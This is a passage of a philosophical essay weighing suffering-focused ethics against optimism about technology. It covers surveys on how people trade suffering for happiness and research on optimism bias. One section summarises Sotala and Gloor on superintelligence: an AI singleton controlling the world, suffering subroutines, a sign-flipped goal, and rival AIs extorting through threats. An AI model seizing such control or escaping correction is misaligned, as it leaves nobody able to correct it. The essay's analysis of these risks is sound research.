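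Vinding infers that people generally find it more valuable to prevent a very large unhappy population than to create a very large happy one. He also cites a pilot study in which 172 participants wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, about a third chose minimising suffering as the best aim for a future civilisation, more than chose any other answer.

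These views still give suffering extra weight. The pilot study's participants did so openly, with the same 100 to 1 weight that Ada uses. Caviola and colleagues also found that people weigh misery somewhat more than happiness even when told the two are equally intense.

The preferences about population size have a similar effect, though less obviously. Suppose that *n* happy lives are worth the square root of *n*, while each miserable life counts in full as −1. One happy life then balances one miserable life. But a hundred happy lives are worth only 10, so they balance only ten miserable lives, a ratio of 10 to 1. Ten billion happy lives balance only 100,000 miserable ones, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. In a large enough population, someone who never meant to give suffering special importance would treat it much as a strongly suffering-focused person does.

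The surveys are also weaker evidence about s-risks than Vinding's title suggests. None of the populations was larger than ten billion, so he has to extrapolate to astronomical numbers, and he says that studies should test this directly. He also allows that worries about overpopulation may have influenced the answers, even though the researchers told participants there would be no overpopulation. Such worries could explain why people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Participants' preferences between civilisations also don't show how likely either one is or what anybody can do about it, and Daniel thinks we need to know both before choosing a priority.

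Vinding claims that governments which represented popular views would give more priority to preventing vast misery than to creating vast happiness, not that those views are correct. An official who thought that happiness and suffering mattered equally could therefore support work on s-risks because the public wanted it, but her reason would depend on other people giving suffering extra weight. The surveys could justify some public spending on this basis. Respondents weren't asked to choose between preventing s-risks and preventing the deaths of everyone now alive, so the results don't show that the public would put s-risks first.

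## Can preventing severe suffering go with optimism about technology and flourishing?

In the pilot study that Vinding cites, participants would create a new world only if it had about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one. Technology might bring us closer to such a world, for example by curing chronic pain or producing meat without animals. Someone who puts preventing severe suffering first can hope for this and work towards it. Whether she can also be an optimist about technology depends on what an optimist has to believe.

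### Two kinds of optimism about technology

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. He adapts this from Prescott's account of pessimism, on which the bad prevails. A strong techno-optimist is certain that the good will prevail by a wide margin and thinks technology is enough to achieve this. A weak techno-optimist thinks only that the good might narrowly prevail, with technology playing an important part.

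According to Danaher, any argument for techno-optimism needs four premises: the facts about the present or the future, the values by which to judge them, the claim that the good probably prevails by those values, and the claim that technology probably plays a key role in this.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* fits this template well. Pinker argues that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, democracy and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years, and he gives science and innovation much of the credit. Ada could accept all his figures and still deny that the good prevails, because she gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness.

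The facts about happiness are also open to dispute. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who phoned students at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger admits that the data aren't significant, and a person might decline to relive a bus ride because it was dull rather than painful. But the study is a reminder that longer and richer lives needn't feel good from moment to moment.

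Danaher suggests that an optimist can answer disputes about values by showing that life is getting better by many standards. On this argument, critics must then either concede that the good prevails whichever value they care about, or claim that nothing has any value. Crisp's pessimist can instead agree that health, knowledge and freedom are all valuable and increasing, and still hold that none of them makes up for an hour of torture.

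A less demanding definition only requires an optimist to think that technology makes things better than they would otherwise be. Danaher rejects it because if the world were terrible and technology gave everybody an extra ice cream every week, this slight improvement would give us little reason for optimism. Requiring a substantial improvement doesn't satisfy him either, because any threshold seems arbitrary unless it is the point where the good begins to prevail.

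The ice cream example shows that trivial improvements aren't enough for optimism, but Danaher's definition seems too strict. A doctor who expects new vaccines to save millions of children is surely an optimist about vaccines, even if she has never asked whether the world contains more good than evil. The less demanding definition is also more useful for deciding what to do. When deciding whether to welcome a new technology, we want to know whether it will make things better or worse, and it can make things better even if the world remains bad overall.

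Someone with this second kind of optimism still has to consider risks. Suppose a technology has a 99 per cent chance of adding 100 units of happiness and a 1 per cent chance of adding 1,000 units of suffering. The expected result is 99 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, so the technology is a good bet for anyone who gives suffering less than 9.9 times the weight of happiness. Anyone who gives suffering more weight than that should oppose the technology, even if they agree that it will almost certainly do good.

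So optimism of the first kind always depends on how much weight a person gives suffering. Optimism of the second kind often doesn't, because some technologies, such as a safe and effective painkiller, make things better however much weight suffering is given.

### A smaller share of a larger population

Imagine a world of 10 billion people, where one person in ten is miserable and the rest are happy. Over the next few centuries, technology cuts the share of miserable people to one in a hundred, while the population grows a thousandfold, to 10 trillion. The number of miserable people rises from 1 billion to 100 billion. A person who foresaw this would be right to expect enormous progress and to fear a hundredfold increase in misery.

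Whether she should welcome such a future depends on her values. In the table, each happy life counts as 1 and each miserable life as the negative of the moral weight on suffering. Totals are in billions.

| Moral weight on suffering | At the start | Smaller share, same population | Smaller share, larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.8 | 9,800 |
| 10 | −1 | 8.9 | 8,900 |
| 100 | −91 | −0.1 | −100 |

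If the population stays the same, cutting the share of misery improves the world at every weight. Someone with a weight of 100 still thinks the world is very slightly bad on balance, so she is an optimist only in the second sense. If the population also grows, she thinks the world has become worse than it was at the start, while people with a weight of 1 or 10 think it has become vastly better.

The number of miserable people falls only if their share shrinks faster than the population grows. If one in ten people were miserable and the population grew a thousandfold, the share would have to drop below one in ten thousand. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. To keep the number of miserable minds around that star to a billion, a civilisation would have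 to limit misery to one mind in ten million billion.

Environmentalists make a similar point about resources. Danaher says the weight of an aluminium drinks can fell from 85 grams in the 1950s to 12.75 grams in 2011, which some optimists take as a sign that economies can grow while using fewer resources. But if manufacturers made more than about seven times as many cans, they would use more aluminium than before. Critics say that growth in production usually outweighs such savings, and that total resource use keeps rising on most measures.

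Sotala and Gloor's terms help separate these possibilities. In an astronomical suffering outcome, an s-risk has come true, though the miserable may be only a small fraction of the population. In a net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live. Someone who weighs happy and miserable lives equally can be confident that the future will be good overall, and so not expect a pan-generational net suffering outcome, but still fear an astronomical suffering outcome.

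The same technology could be a reason for both optimism and fear. Carl Shulman, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that happiness could outweigh suffering if even a few people used advanced technology to produce as much pleasure as possible. Sotala and Gloor reply that someone could use the same technology to produce suffering in order to extort concessions from people who want to prevent it. This makes astronomical suffering more likely, even if happiness exceeds it.

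### Von Hartmann on progress

Eduard von Hartmann, who thought ours was the best possible world but worse than no world at all, also believed in progress. Loemker (1967), in *Hartmann, Eduard von (1842–1906)*, explains that Hartmann came to judge the world by five standards: pleasure, purposiveness, beauty, morality and religiosity. He was a pessimist by the standard of pleasure, because he thought life contains more misery than happiness. By the other four he was what he called a "teleological-evolutionary" optimist, believing the world was developing towards a goal.

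These positions are consistent, just as a school can improve its exam results while its pupils become less happy. But Hartmann's optimism is very different from most people's hopes for technology. He considered it an illusion that a future state of the world would bring happiness, as he did the beliefs that we already have it or will find it after death. He also thought that every assessment of value involves pleasure and pain to some extent, so misery still counts in the overall assessment. He believed the goal of progress was the end of the world, which would come when consciousness was mature enough to extinguish the universal will.

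A modern reader can separate the standards as Hartmann does without sharing his view of where history is going. She might believe that science and justice will keep advancing, and that these advances are valuable in themselves, but doubt that people will be any happier. She would be optimistic about progress, but her concern about suffering would rest partly on a forecast.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

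David Pearce is much more hopeful about happiness. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. His followers call this the Abolitionist Project.

Pearce answers the worry that animals need pain to avoid injury by proposing that "gradients of bliss" could motivate minds instead, an idea Sotala and Gloor mention. A woman who touched a hot stove, for example, would feel less wonderful than she did a moment before, and the drop would make her pull her hand away.

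Danaher uses Pearce's ideas to answer another objection, that technology can't make us lastingly happier because we get used to every improvement. Pearce thinks technology could change this tendency and raise the level of happiness people return to. To abolish suffering, technology would have to raise people's worst moods above zero as well as raising their average. If someone's mood ranges from −5 to 5, raising it by 3 points would make her happier overall but leave her with moods as low as −2. To never suffer, she would need a rise of more than 5 points.

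Pearce combines this hope with a strict view of suffering. Sotala and Gloor quote him as saying that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some could "notionally justify the indescribable horrors of Auschwitz", and they take this to express the intuition that nothing can counterbalance torture. According to Vinding's *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Pearce also holds that minimising suffering should be our overriding moral aim. Someone can therefore hold one of the strictest views about suffering and be among the most ambitious optimists about technology.

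Vinding agrees with Pearce that humanity should ideally use biotechnology to abolish suffering, provided this is the best way to minimise it. But he doesn't think people with limited time and money should make the project their priority.

One of his reasons is that some studies suggest people who have suffered become more empathetic. So if we are going to edit genes, he thinks increasing compassion is more promising than removing the capacity to suffer. This seems the weakest of his reasons, because it would be surprising if suffering were the only or the best way to make people kind.

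Vinding also thinks the main obstacle is people's unwillingness to do what the project requires. Pearce largely agrees that the obstacle is social and political, but he says we can't seriously debate the future of sentience until we know what is technically possible. Vinding replies that ending factory farming is technically straightforward, yet most people still pay for its products. This is a strong reply, and it fits Danaher's view that technology is never enough by itself and needs good institutions for choosing between ideas. Markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, but neither selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail.

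His most important reason is that the worst possible futures may contain most of the suffering we should expect. Someone who wants to prevent suffering should therefore concentrate on those futures, just as a government that wants more tax revenue should concentrate on the rich, who have most of the money. A future in which humanity completes the Abolitionist Project is almost by definition not one of the worst.

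Suppose that Earth now produces one unit of suffering a year and that campaigning could end it a century sooner, preventing 100 units. Suppose also that the worst future would contain a million units a year for a million years, or 10<sup>12</sup> units. Reducing the chance of that future by one in a billion would prevent 1,000 units on average. This comparison supports Vinding if anyone can reliably achieve even that small a reduction, but Kruus and others have raised doubts about influencing the distant future.

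Vinding's last objection is to the word "abolish". People tend to care more about helping ten out of ten individuals than about helping ten out of a hundred, so removing all suffering in one place can seem better than a much larger reduction elsewhere. Complete abolition also invites the objection that eliminating pain altogether is risky, whereas few people object to reducing agony.

A defender of Pearce could compare suffering to smallpox. Eradicating smallpox was plausibly the best way to make sure it never spread to other planets, and perhaps the same is true of suffering. Vinding answers that smallpox was a much simpler problem, since it never had a useful function in the people it infected. He adds that if smallpox still existed, governments would already be paying to eradicate it, so people worried about its spread into space could do more good elsewhere. The first answer is convincing,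 but the second doesn't apply to suffering, because governments aren't funding its abolition.

The two men share the same values and agree that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the main priority for reducing suffering, but they disagree about which work would help most. Vinding still thinks that promoting Pearce's project is better than the vast majority of things people could do. He also says that Pearce's hopeful vision gradually led him to make suffering his priority. He quotes Tomasik, whose forecast is very gloomy, as saying that the book was a key influence on him too.

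### Superintelligence as a cause and a cure

Sotala and Gloor expect superintelligent AI to matter for both causing and preventing s-risks. They argue that a superintelligence might establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If the superintelligence had the right values, it could then prevent almost any bad outcome.

A singleton would be useful because competition can produce results that nobody wants. For example, most future minds might be digital copies of human brains that work all the time. Bostrom points out that anxious or unhappy minds could be the most productive, and employers who cared about their workers might then lose out to those who didn't. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good.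 A singleton could protect the workers without relying on luck.

Efforts to prevent severe suffering could also stop people from using technology for cruelty. Players already kill thousands of simulated opponents in computer games. If future opponents could suffer, a popular game might have far more victims than players.

But a superintelligence with the wrong values could cause suffering on the same scale. It might rely on suffering subroutines, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour. Sotala and Gloor suggest that these subroutines might experience little happiness to make up for their suffering. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and other resources. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might therefore have a use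 only for the negative emotions.

An AI with nearly the right values could be dangerous too. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the human record might take such priorities too seriously. If an AI had a complete account of what humans value and tried to maximise those values, a small error that reversed the sign of its goal would make it maximise the opposite.

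Sotala and Gloor recommend general research on making AI share human values, since most people don't want astronomical suffering. They also propose simpler, less ambitious fallback goals that would take over if the main goal failed. It should be easier to design an AI that avoids creating hellish futures than one that creates an ideal future. But the fallback goal shouldn't simply be to reduce suffering, because rival AIs could then influence the AI by threatening to create suffering.

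They conclude that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. But they don't estimate how likely any of their scenarios is, so their claim about probability is much less secure than their claim about severity. Their proposed cure also carries a risk, because a singleton with enough control to prevent almost any disaster would leave nobody able to correct its mistakes.

Their position is compatible with either optimism or pessimism about AI. Someone who agrees with them might welcome superintelligence if she expected its designers to succeed and want to delay it if she didn't, without any change in her values.

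### What flourishing is for

Many people would think Ord's painless world of muzak and potatoes a sad end for humanity, and they may suspect that anyone who puts preventing suffering first wouldn't mind it.

A commitment to preventing severe suffering can usually go with optimism about technology and flourishing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most suffering-focused views are pluralistic, so someone who holds one can also value a flourishing future for its own sake.

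Some Epicureans and Buddhists think that untroubled people lack nothing, and they value happiness only because it frees us from suffering. As Sotala and Gloor explain it, when we aren't enjoying ourselves, we notice hunger, boredom, worry and the wish for something better, and pleasure makes us forget them for a while. Someone absorbed in music or deep in meditation may be free of these troubles without intense pleasure. On this view, a civilisation of calm, absorbed people would be flourishing, and making them ecstatic wouldn't improve it.

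Even the strictest views, which give happiness no value of its own, can recommend a good deal of it. In *Suffering-focused ethics and the importance of happiness*, Vinding argues that people who want to reduce suffering need fulfilling lives to keep working at it for decades, to cope with setbacks, and to attract others, because people judge a movement partly by how well its members seem to be doing. Few will adopt a moral view that looks likely to make them miserable. Vinding doesn't recommend pretending to be happy, which he thinks would backfire.

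In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) extends this to many other things that people value. He assumes for the sake of argument that only suffering matters in itself. Personal autonomy would still be worth protecting, because people suffer when others control them and because rulers who claim to know best tend to abuse their power. Different cultures would be worth preserving partly because they may have found ways of dealing with suffering that nobody has studied yet. Friendship, learning and enjoyment help protect people from burnout.

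These arguments give people who work on suffering excellent reasons to look after themselves. Hartmann is an early example of someone who did. Loemker remarks that his pessimism didn't keep him from two happy marriages. But if flourishing matters only as a means, it stops mattering when it has no further use. Ajantaival accepts that beyond some point, more well-being no longer makes someone more helpful, and that nobody's well-being can by itself offset intense suffering elsewhere.

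On a view that counts only suffering, we would have no reason to send a novel to a perfectly content man living alone on a remote island, even if he would love it. He wouldn't miss the book, and nothing he does would ever affect anyone else. Cases this isolated are very rare, so the implication hardly matters for daily life. It matters much more for the distant future, where the question is whether to create trillions of happy people whom nobody needs.

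Vinding's change of mind shows how someone can care about existing lives without wanting to create new ones. He used to be a classical utilitarian and thought an empty universe would be tragic. He reasoned that death is bad because it cuts a conscious life short, so failing to create a happy life must be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering it causes and the wishes and plans it frustrates, none of which applies to someone who is never born.

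### Which combinations are consistent

Whether a concern for suffering fits with optimism depends on both the view of value and the kind of optimism.

| View of value | Optimism that technology makes things better | Optimism that technology helps the good prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | Consistent | Consistent |
| Suffering has a higher but finite weight | Consistent, though a growing population can make the weight decisive | Consistent if enough happiness is expected for that weight |
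| Lexical view | Consistent if technology reduces the suffering that nothing can outweigh | Consistent only for a future without such suffering |
| Only suffering counts | Consistent if technology reduces suffering | Inconsistent |

On the last view, nothing is good in itself, so the good can never prevail. The best possible future would contain nothing bad. Someone who expected such a future might be delighted, but she wouldn't be an optimist in Danaher's sense.

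A lexical view is most likely to cause trouble when combined with the belief that a future containing some agony will be good overall. Suppose a woman says that no amount of good could make up for an hour of torture. She also expects a magnificent civilisation, lasting a billion years, in which a few people will be tortured before the authorities can stop it. If she calls that future good on balance, she contradicts herself, because she implies that the good does make up for the torture.

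A larger or happier civilisation wouldn't make her beliefs consistent, but she could revise one of them. She might give suffering an extremely high weight instead of absolute priority, so that a large enough civilisation would be worth a few hours of torture. Or she might say that knowledge or justice can outweigh torture, although happiness can't. This would be consistent, but few people who find torture too terrible for any happiness to outweigh will think that mathematical knowledge can.

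She could also be more precise about which period she is judging. Danaher distinguishes optimism about the present from optimism about the future, and an optimist about the future might claim only that the good will prevail at some later date. If Pearce's project succeeded in 2500, a person with a lexical view who also valued happiness could call the world good from then on. She would still have to say that the whole period from today onwards was worse than nothing, because people will be tortured before 2500 and nothing afterwards can make up for it.

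Without revising her views, she can believe that technology will make the future much better than it would otherwise be. If a medical discovery or a stable peace reduced the number of people tortured from a million to ten, she should consider it one of the greatest achievements in history. She would have good reason to spend her life working toward it, and she wouldn't need van der Lugt's hope against expectation, because she might fully expect to succeed.

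## How can one tell which motive a person has?

Someone who spends her life preventing torture may never have asked whether her expectations about the future or her moral values led her to that work. We can find out by imagining that one changed while the other stayed the same, and asking whether she would still do the work.

### A two-way test

Suppose a woman's top priority is preventing s-risks. We first ask her to keep her values but imagine that the future will contain far more happiness than she now expects, and just as much suffering. Then we ask her to keep her actual forecast but imagine that she gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Each time, we ask whether preventing s-risks would still come first.

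| With a happier forecast | With equal weights | What her concern rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | Remains | Her forecast |
| Remains | Fades | Her values |
| Fades | Fades | Both together |
| Remains | Remains | Something else, such as neglectedness or aversion to risk |

Ben weighs happiness and suffering equally but expects more suffering, so he would lose his concern if he came to expect enough happiness. Weighing them equally would not change his concern, because he already does. Crisp's pessimist, who thinks nothing can make up for an hour of torture, would stay concerned however much happiness she expected, but would lose her concern if she came to weigh happiness and suffering equally, as long as she expects a mostly happy future.

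Ada's motive is harder to identify, because she would think the future well worth having if she either weighted happiness and suffering equally or had a happy enough forecast. So we should also ask how much happier the forecast would have to be. With her weight of 100 on suffering, 500 units of happiness per unit of suffering would be plenty. If she needed a trillion, her concern would rest almost entirely on her values.

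The happier forecast has to add happiness without removing the danger. If we told people that s-risks were impossible, they would all stop working on them whatever their values, so we couldn't learn their motives from their answers. We also have to describe the futures concretely, for instance as a hundred more peaceful planets with no change in the number of people being tortured. Otherwise Ada could express her values as a forecast just by changing her units.

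People may also be wrong about what they would do if they changed their minds. The test is more reliable when someone has written down her reasons, because we can check which assumptions her argument depends on.

### What some advocates would answer

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor are fairly hopeful about the future but still concerned about s-risks. Giving happiness and suffering equal weight would weaken their case more than the hopeful forecast does. They say that s-risks should come before extinction risks particularly from a suffering-focused perspective, and they accept as a valid concern that, for people who care about both happiness and suffering, there could be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. They reply that s-risks may be more neglected and easier to reduce, so part of their case would survive equal weights. They don't state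 their own weights, so we can't work out how much more hopeful their forecast would have to be to change their priorities.

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding holds that we should put people's interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else. Extra happiness for others doesn't reduce the victims' suffering, so a more optimistic forecast wouldn't change this priority, though giving up the principle would.

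Knutsson goes further and writes that positive welfare does not exist, so he would see nothing good in a forecast of more happiness. If he came to count happiness and suffering equally, he would lose his main reason for thinking an empty world is best, but he could keep some of his objections based on consent and risk.

Even Tomasik, for all his gloom about space colonisation, doesn't clearly resemble Ben. His estimate counts only suffering, so adding happiness wouldn't change it.

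These writers' concern depends much more on their values than on a belief that suffering will exceed happiness. We can't assume the same about everyone who shares their priority. People who start organisations to reduce suffering are likely to have unusual values, while a donor who reads their work might be persuaded mainly by the scenarios it describes.

### Does depression explain the concern?

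Robert Miles's joke about undiagnosed depression suggests that people focus on suffering risks because they already feel miserable and then find a philosophy to match, not because forecasts or moral arguments persuaded them.

Vinding argues in *The dismal dismissal of suffering-focused views* that remarks like this distort the debate, because most people feel some pressure not to hold views that their peers call crazy. An acquaintance of his who found antinatalism plausible took an introductory course on effective altruism, where another participant compared antinatalism to an edgier version of high school atheism. The acquaintance felt unwelcome and lost enthusiasm for taking part. Vinding also thinks the charge of cowardice is backwards, since it takes courage to face the worst suffering and to defend an unpopular view. He asks critics for arguments instead of insults. His examples show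 that some prominent people have been dismissive, but not how many people have changed their views as a result.

Where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true. Suppose an anxious man thinks he smells gas in his kitchen. His anxiety may be why he noticed, but whether there is a leak depends on the pipes. But if he smells gas in every kitchen he enters, his smelling it in this one is very weak evidence of a leak. A reading from a gas detector would still be just as reliable.

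We can treat moral intuitions in the same way, if they are evidence at all. Suppose calm people have a 60 per cent chance of feeling that nothing could outweigh torture if that claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who started with even odds should move to three to one in favour of the claim after learning that a calm person has the intuition. Suppose also that severely depressed people have a 90 per cent chance of feeling this way whether or not the claim is true. Learning that a severely depressed person has the intuition should not change the odds.

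This would weaken the evidence from one person's intuition, but it wouldn't affect arguments that don't rely on that intuition. Mogensen's derivation, for example, starts from premises that many cheerful people accept. A depressed person may also know something that others don't, just as Crisp thinks torture victims may be better judges of torture. A happy person's belief that joy can make up for agony needs the same scrutiny, because a good mood might produce that belief whether or not it is true.

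In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans how much happiness a world would need to make up for its suffering, and how happy they themselves felt, both at that moment and in general. Neither rating of their own happiness correlated with the amount they required. People who were less willing to relive their worst day in exchange for reliving their best one required slightly more happiness, with a correlation of 0.11. Since the sample was large enough to detect even that weak relationship, mood probably has little effect on how most people answer this question.

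That counts against the simplest version of the depression explanation, but not decisively, because the researchers used single questions about happiness, not a clinical measure of depression, and ordinary participants don't hold the strict views that Miles was joking about. Even if people who work on s-risks were unusually depressed, we would still have to find out whether the depression came before the work, since Althaus and Gloor warn that the work itself may lead to depression.

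### Does optimism explain the neglect?

Althaus and Gloor also explain optimism psychologically. They think people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and overestimate how likely the outcomes they want are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against Wishful Thinking* suggests that people may be optimistic because it makes them look more competent than they are. Althaus and Gloor add that it would be unfair to explain every optimist's view this way.

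For the claim about optimism, they cite *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias* (Sharot, Riccardi and colleagues, 2007). Yong (2009) describes the experiment in *The neuroscience of optimism*. Eighteen people had their brains scanned while they remembered past events or imagined future ones, prompted by cues such as winning an award or the end of a relationship. They rated how positive and vivid each event was, and filled in a questionnaire about their general optimism. They rated happy future events more positively than happy past ones, and imagined happy future events happening sooner than unhappy ones. Two brain regions, the amygdala and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, were more active when people imagined good future events than bad ones. In the second region, this activity was also stronger in people who scored higher for optimism.

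Sharot and her colleagues relied on earlier research for the claim that people's predictions are too hopeful, such as findings that people underestimate their chance of divorce. Their experiment looked for what happens in the brain and didn't test the claim itself. A reader of Neurocritic's *My amygdala is very optimistic today* (2007) suggested testing it more directly by asking people to predict many chance events with known odds and seeing whether they expect to succeed too often.

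Some psychologists doubt the earlier findings too. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, examine the usual method, which is to ask people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to suffer some misfortune. Perfectly accurate answers can look optimistic. Suppose 5 people out of 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The average risk is 5 per cent. The 95 healthy people are each 5 percentage points below it and the other five are each 95 points above it, so the differences cancel out. But if they all answer on a scale from −3 for "much less likely than average" to +3 for "much more likely", the average answer is

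(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7.

A group can seem very optimistic even when nobody in it has made a mistake. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this effect and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated how likely severe outcomes were, relative to neutral ones. If the same were true of s-risks, people would tend to overestimate how likely s-risks are.

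In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot and colleagues (2011) studied whether people revise their beliefs less when the news is bad. As Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent* reports, 19 people aged 19 to 27 estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as diseases. They then learned how common each event was and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than they expected.

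It can be hard to tell whether news is good or bad. A non-smoker might think that the average person has a 30 per cent chance of some illness and that her own chance is 10 per cent. If she learns that the average is really 20 per cent, that is good news, and she has no reason to raise her own estimate. But a researcher who only compares the 20 per cent with her own 10 per cent will count it as bad news that she ignored.

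Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, concluded from simulations that the method was inappropriate, and found no evidence of bias in five experiments of their own. If the apparent optimism is an artefact of asking about rare bad events, people should look pessimistic when asked about rare good events. According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias*, Shah and colleagues found that they did.

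Sharot and her colleague Neil Garrett argue in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that Shah and colleagues' results are inconsistent and that the bias reappears once the statistical and methodological errors are corrected. A later exchange concerned neutral events. If people seem biased even when there is no good or bad news, the method must be producing the effect. Burton and colleagues reported such a result in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failure to replicate it. The dispute isn't settled, and Discover's suggestion that both camps design an experiment together still seems sensible.

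Even if the bias is real, it supports Althaus and Gloor's argument only to a limited extent. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that it held up under different definitions of good news when people judged their own risks. When people judged risks to the population, they also responded unevenly to good and bad news, but their prior beliefs could account for this. The fate of civilisation is much more like a risk to the population than a personal one, so someone who underestimates their own chance of divorce could still be realistic about factory farming.

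The claim that people avoid thinking about horrors is more promising, because it can explain the neglect of s-risks without assuming that people misjudge how likely they are. Someone might think s-risks are fairly likely and still prefer to read about something else. But this too would only explain why few people work on s-risks. It wouldn't show that the optimists' forecast is wrong, just as Miles's joke doesn't show that negative utilitarians have the wrong values.

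### How people trade suffering against happiness

People taking the two-way test are asked to equalise their moral weights, so it helps to know what weights they start with. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. In the first, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people who were either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. They said what percentage of those people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Others said what percentage of each person's life would have to be happy. Both groups said about 75 per cent on average, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

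Two further experiments varied how intense the feelings were.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

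The first four rows come from one experiment with 356 people, and the last from another with 278. Participants in the second experiment read that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, but still wanted more happy people than unhappy ones. This suggests that people give suffering some extra weight and don't just assume it is more intense. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, much as a classical utilitarian would.

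The ratios are hard to interpret as moral weights. In the experiment with 356 people, participants saw a scale from −100 to 100, with very mild feelings at 1 and −1. Suppose they took "mild" to mean 10 or −10. A classical utilitarian would then want at least ten mildly happy people for every extremely unhappy one. Participants asked for only 4.5, which implies that they gave suffering less than half the weight of happiness. When the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, a classical utilitarian would accept nearly ten unhappy people for each happy one. Participants wanted 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, which implies that they gave suffering 16 times the weight of happiness. They seem to have cared whether most people were happy, as well as how much happiness and suffering there was.

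How researchers put the question matters even more. Caviola and colleagues describe a small pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and the lowest amount of pleasure anyone would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. On the Center for Reducing Suffering's site, Vinding cites a survey of 99 people by Tomasik. About 45 per cent of them said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept a minute of extreme suffering themselves.

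So the average person gives suffering about one and a half times the weight of happiness, or three times, or infinitely more, depending on the question. Some of this may be reluctance to cause harm. A person can think a world is good on balance and still refuse to create it because doing so would hurt someone. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness to create a world than to call it good.

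The extra weight disappeared in another experiment, in which 157 participants imagined adding one person to a world of a million people who felt neither good nor bad. They thought an extremely happy person would improve the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one would make it worse. This also casts doubt on McMahan's claim that most people accept a strong procreation asymmetry. So does a survey by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both morally relevant, and just 15 per cent thought only the suffering was.

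Some answers are hard to defend on any view. Participants tended to prefer a population with 1,000 people in the worst imaginable suffering and another 1,000 in slightly less terrible suffering over a population with only the first 1,000, apparently because the average was better. Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from such intuitions. One reviewer in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* suggests asking whether people would keep their preferences after learning the implications.

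Evolution may also explain why people give suffering more weight. Caviola and colleagues suggest that failing to avoid a danger could have killed our ancestors, whereas missing an opportunity was rarely as harmful. If evolution made the worst pain more intense than the best pleasure, then people who fear it more are responding to a real difference. If it also made people count suffering more when the intensities are equal, that judgement might be a useful habit with no moral significance. The explanation gives reason to doubt only the extra weight at equal intensities, which is fairly small in these surveys.

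These weights can still lead to a negative conclusion when the facts are mostly positive. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the World Happiness Report, which surveys how people rate their own lives, and gets a negative total for humanity. In a related paper, *An Empirical Study on the Human Condition*, Contestabile (2022) acknowledges that such surveys find more happy people than suffering ones, so the negative total comes from the weights. It is also unreliable, because people who rate their lives poorly aren't necessarily suffering anything like torture, and a weight for one kind of suffering may not suit another.

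### Do people who weigh suffering heavily expect worse futures?

If gloomy people were drawn to both bleak forecasts and suffering-focused ethics, the two should tend to go together. Wishful thinking should have the opposite effect, because if people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes they dislike, those who mind suffering most should underestimate its likelihood most and so expect better futures than other people do.

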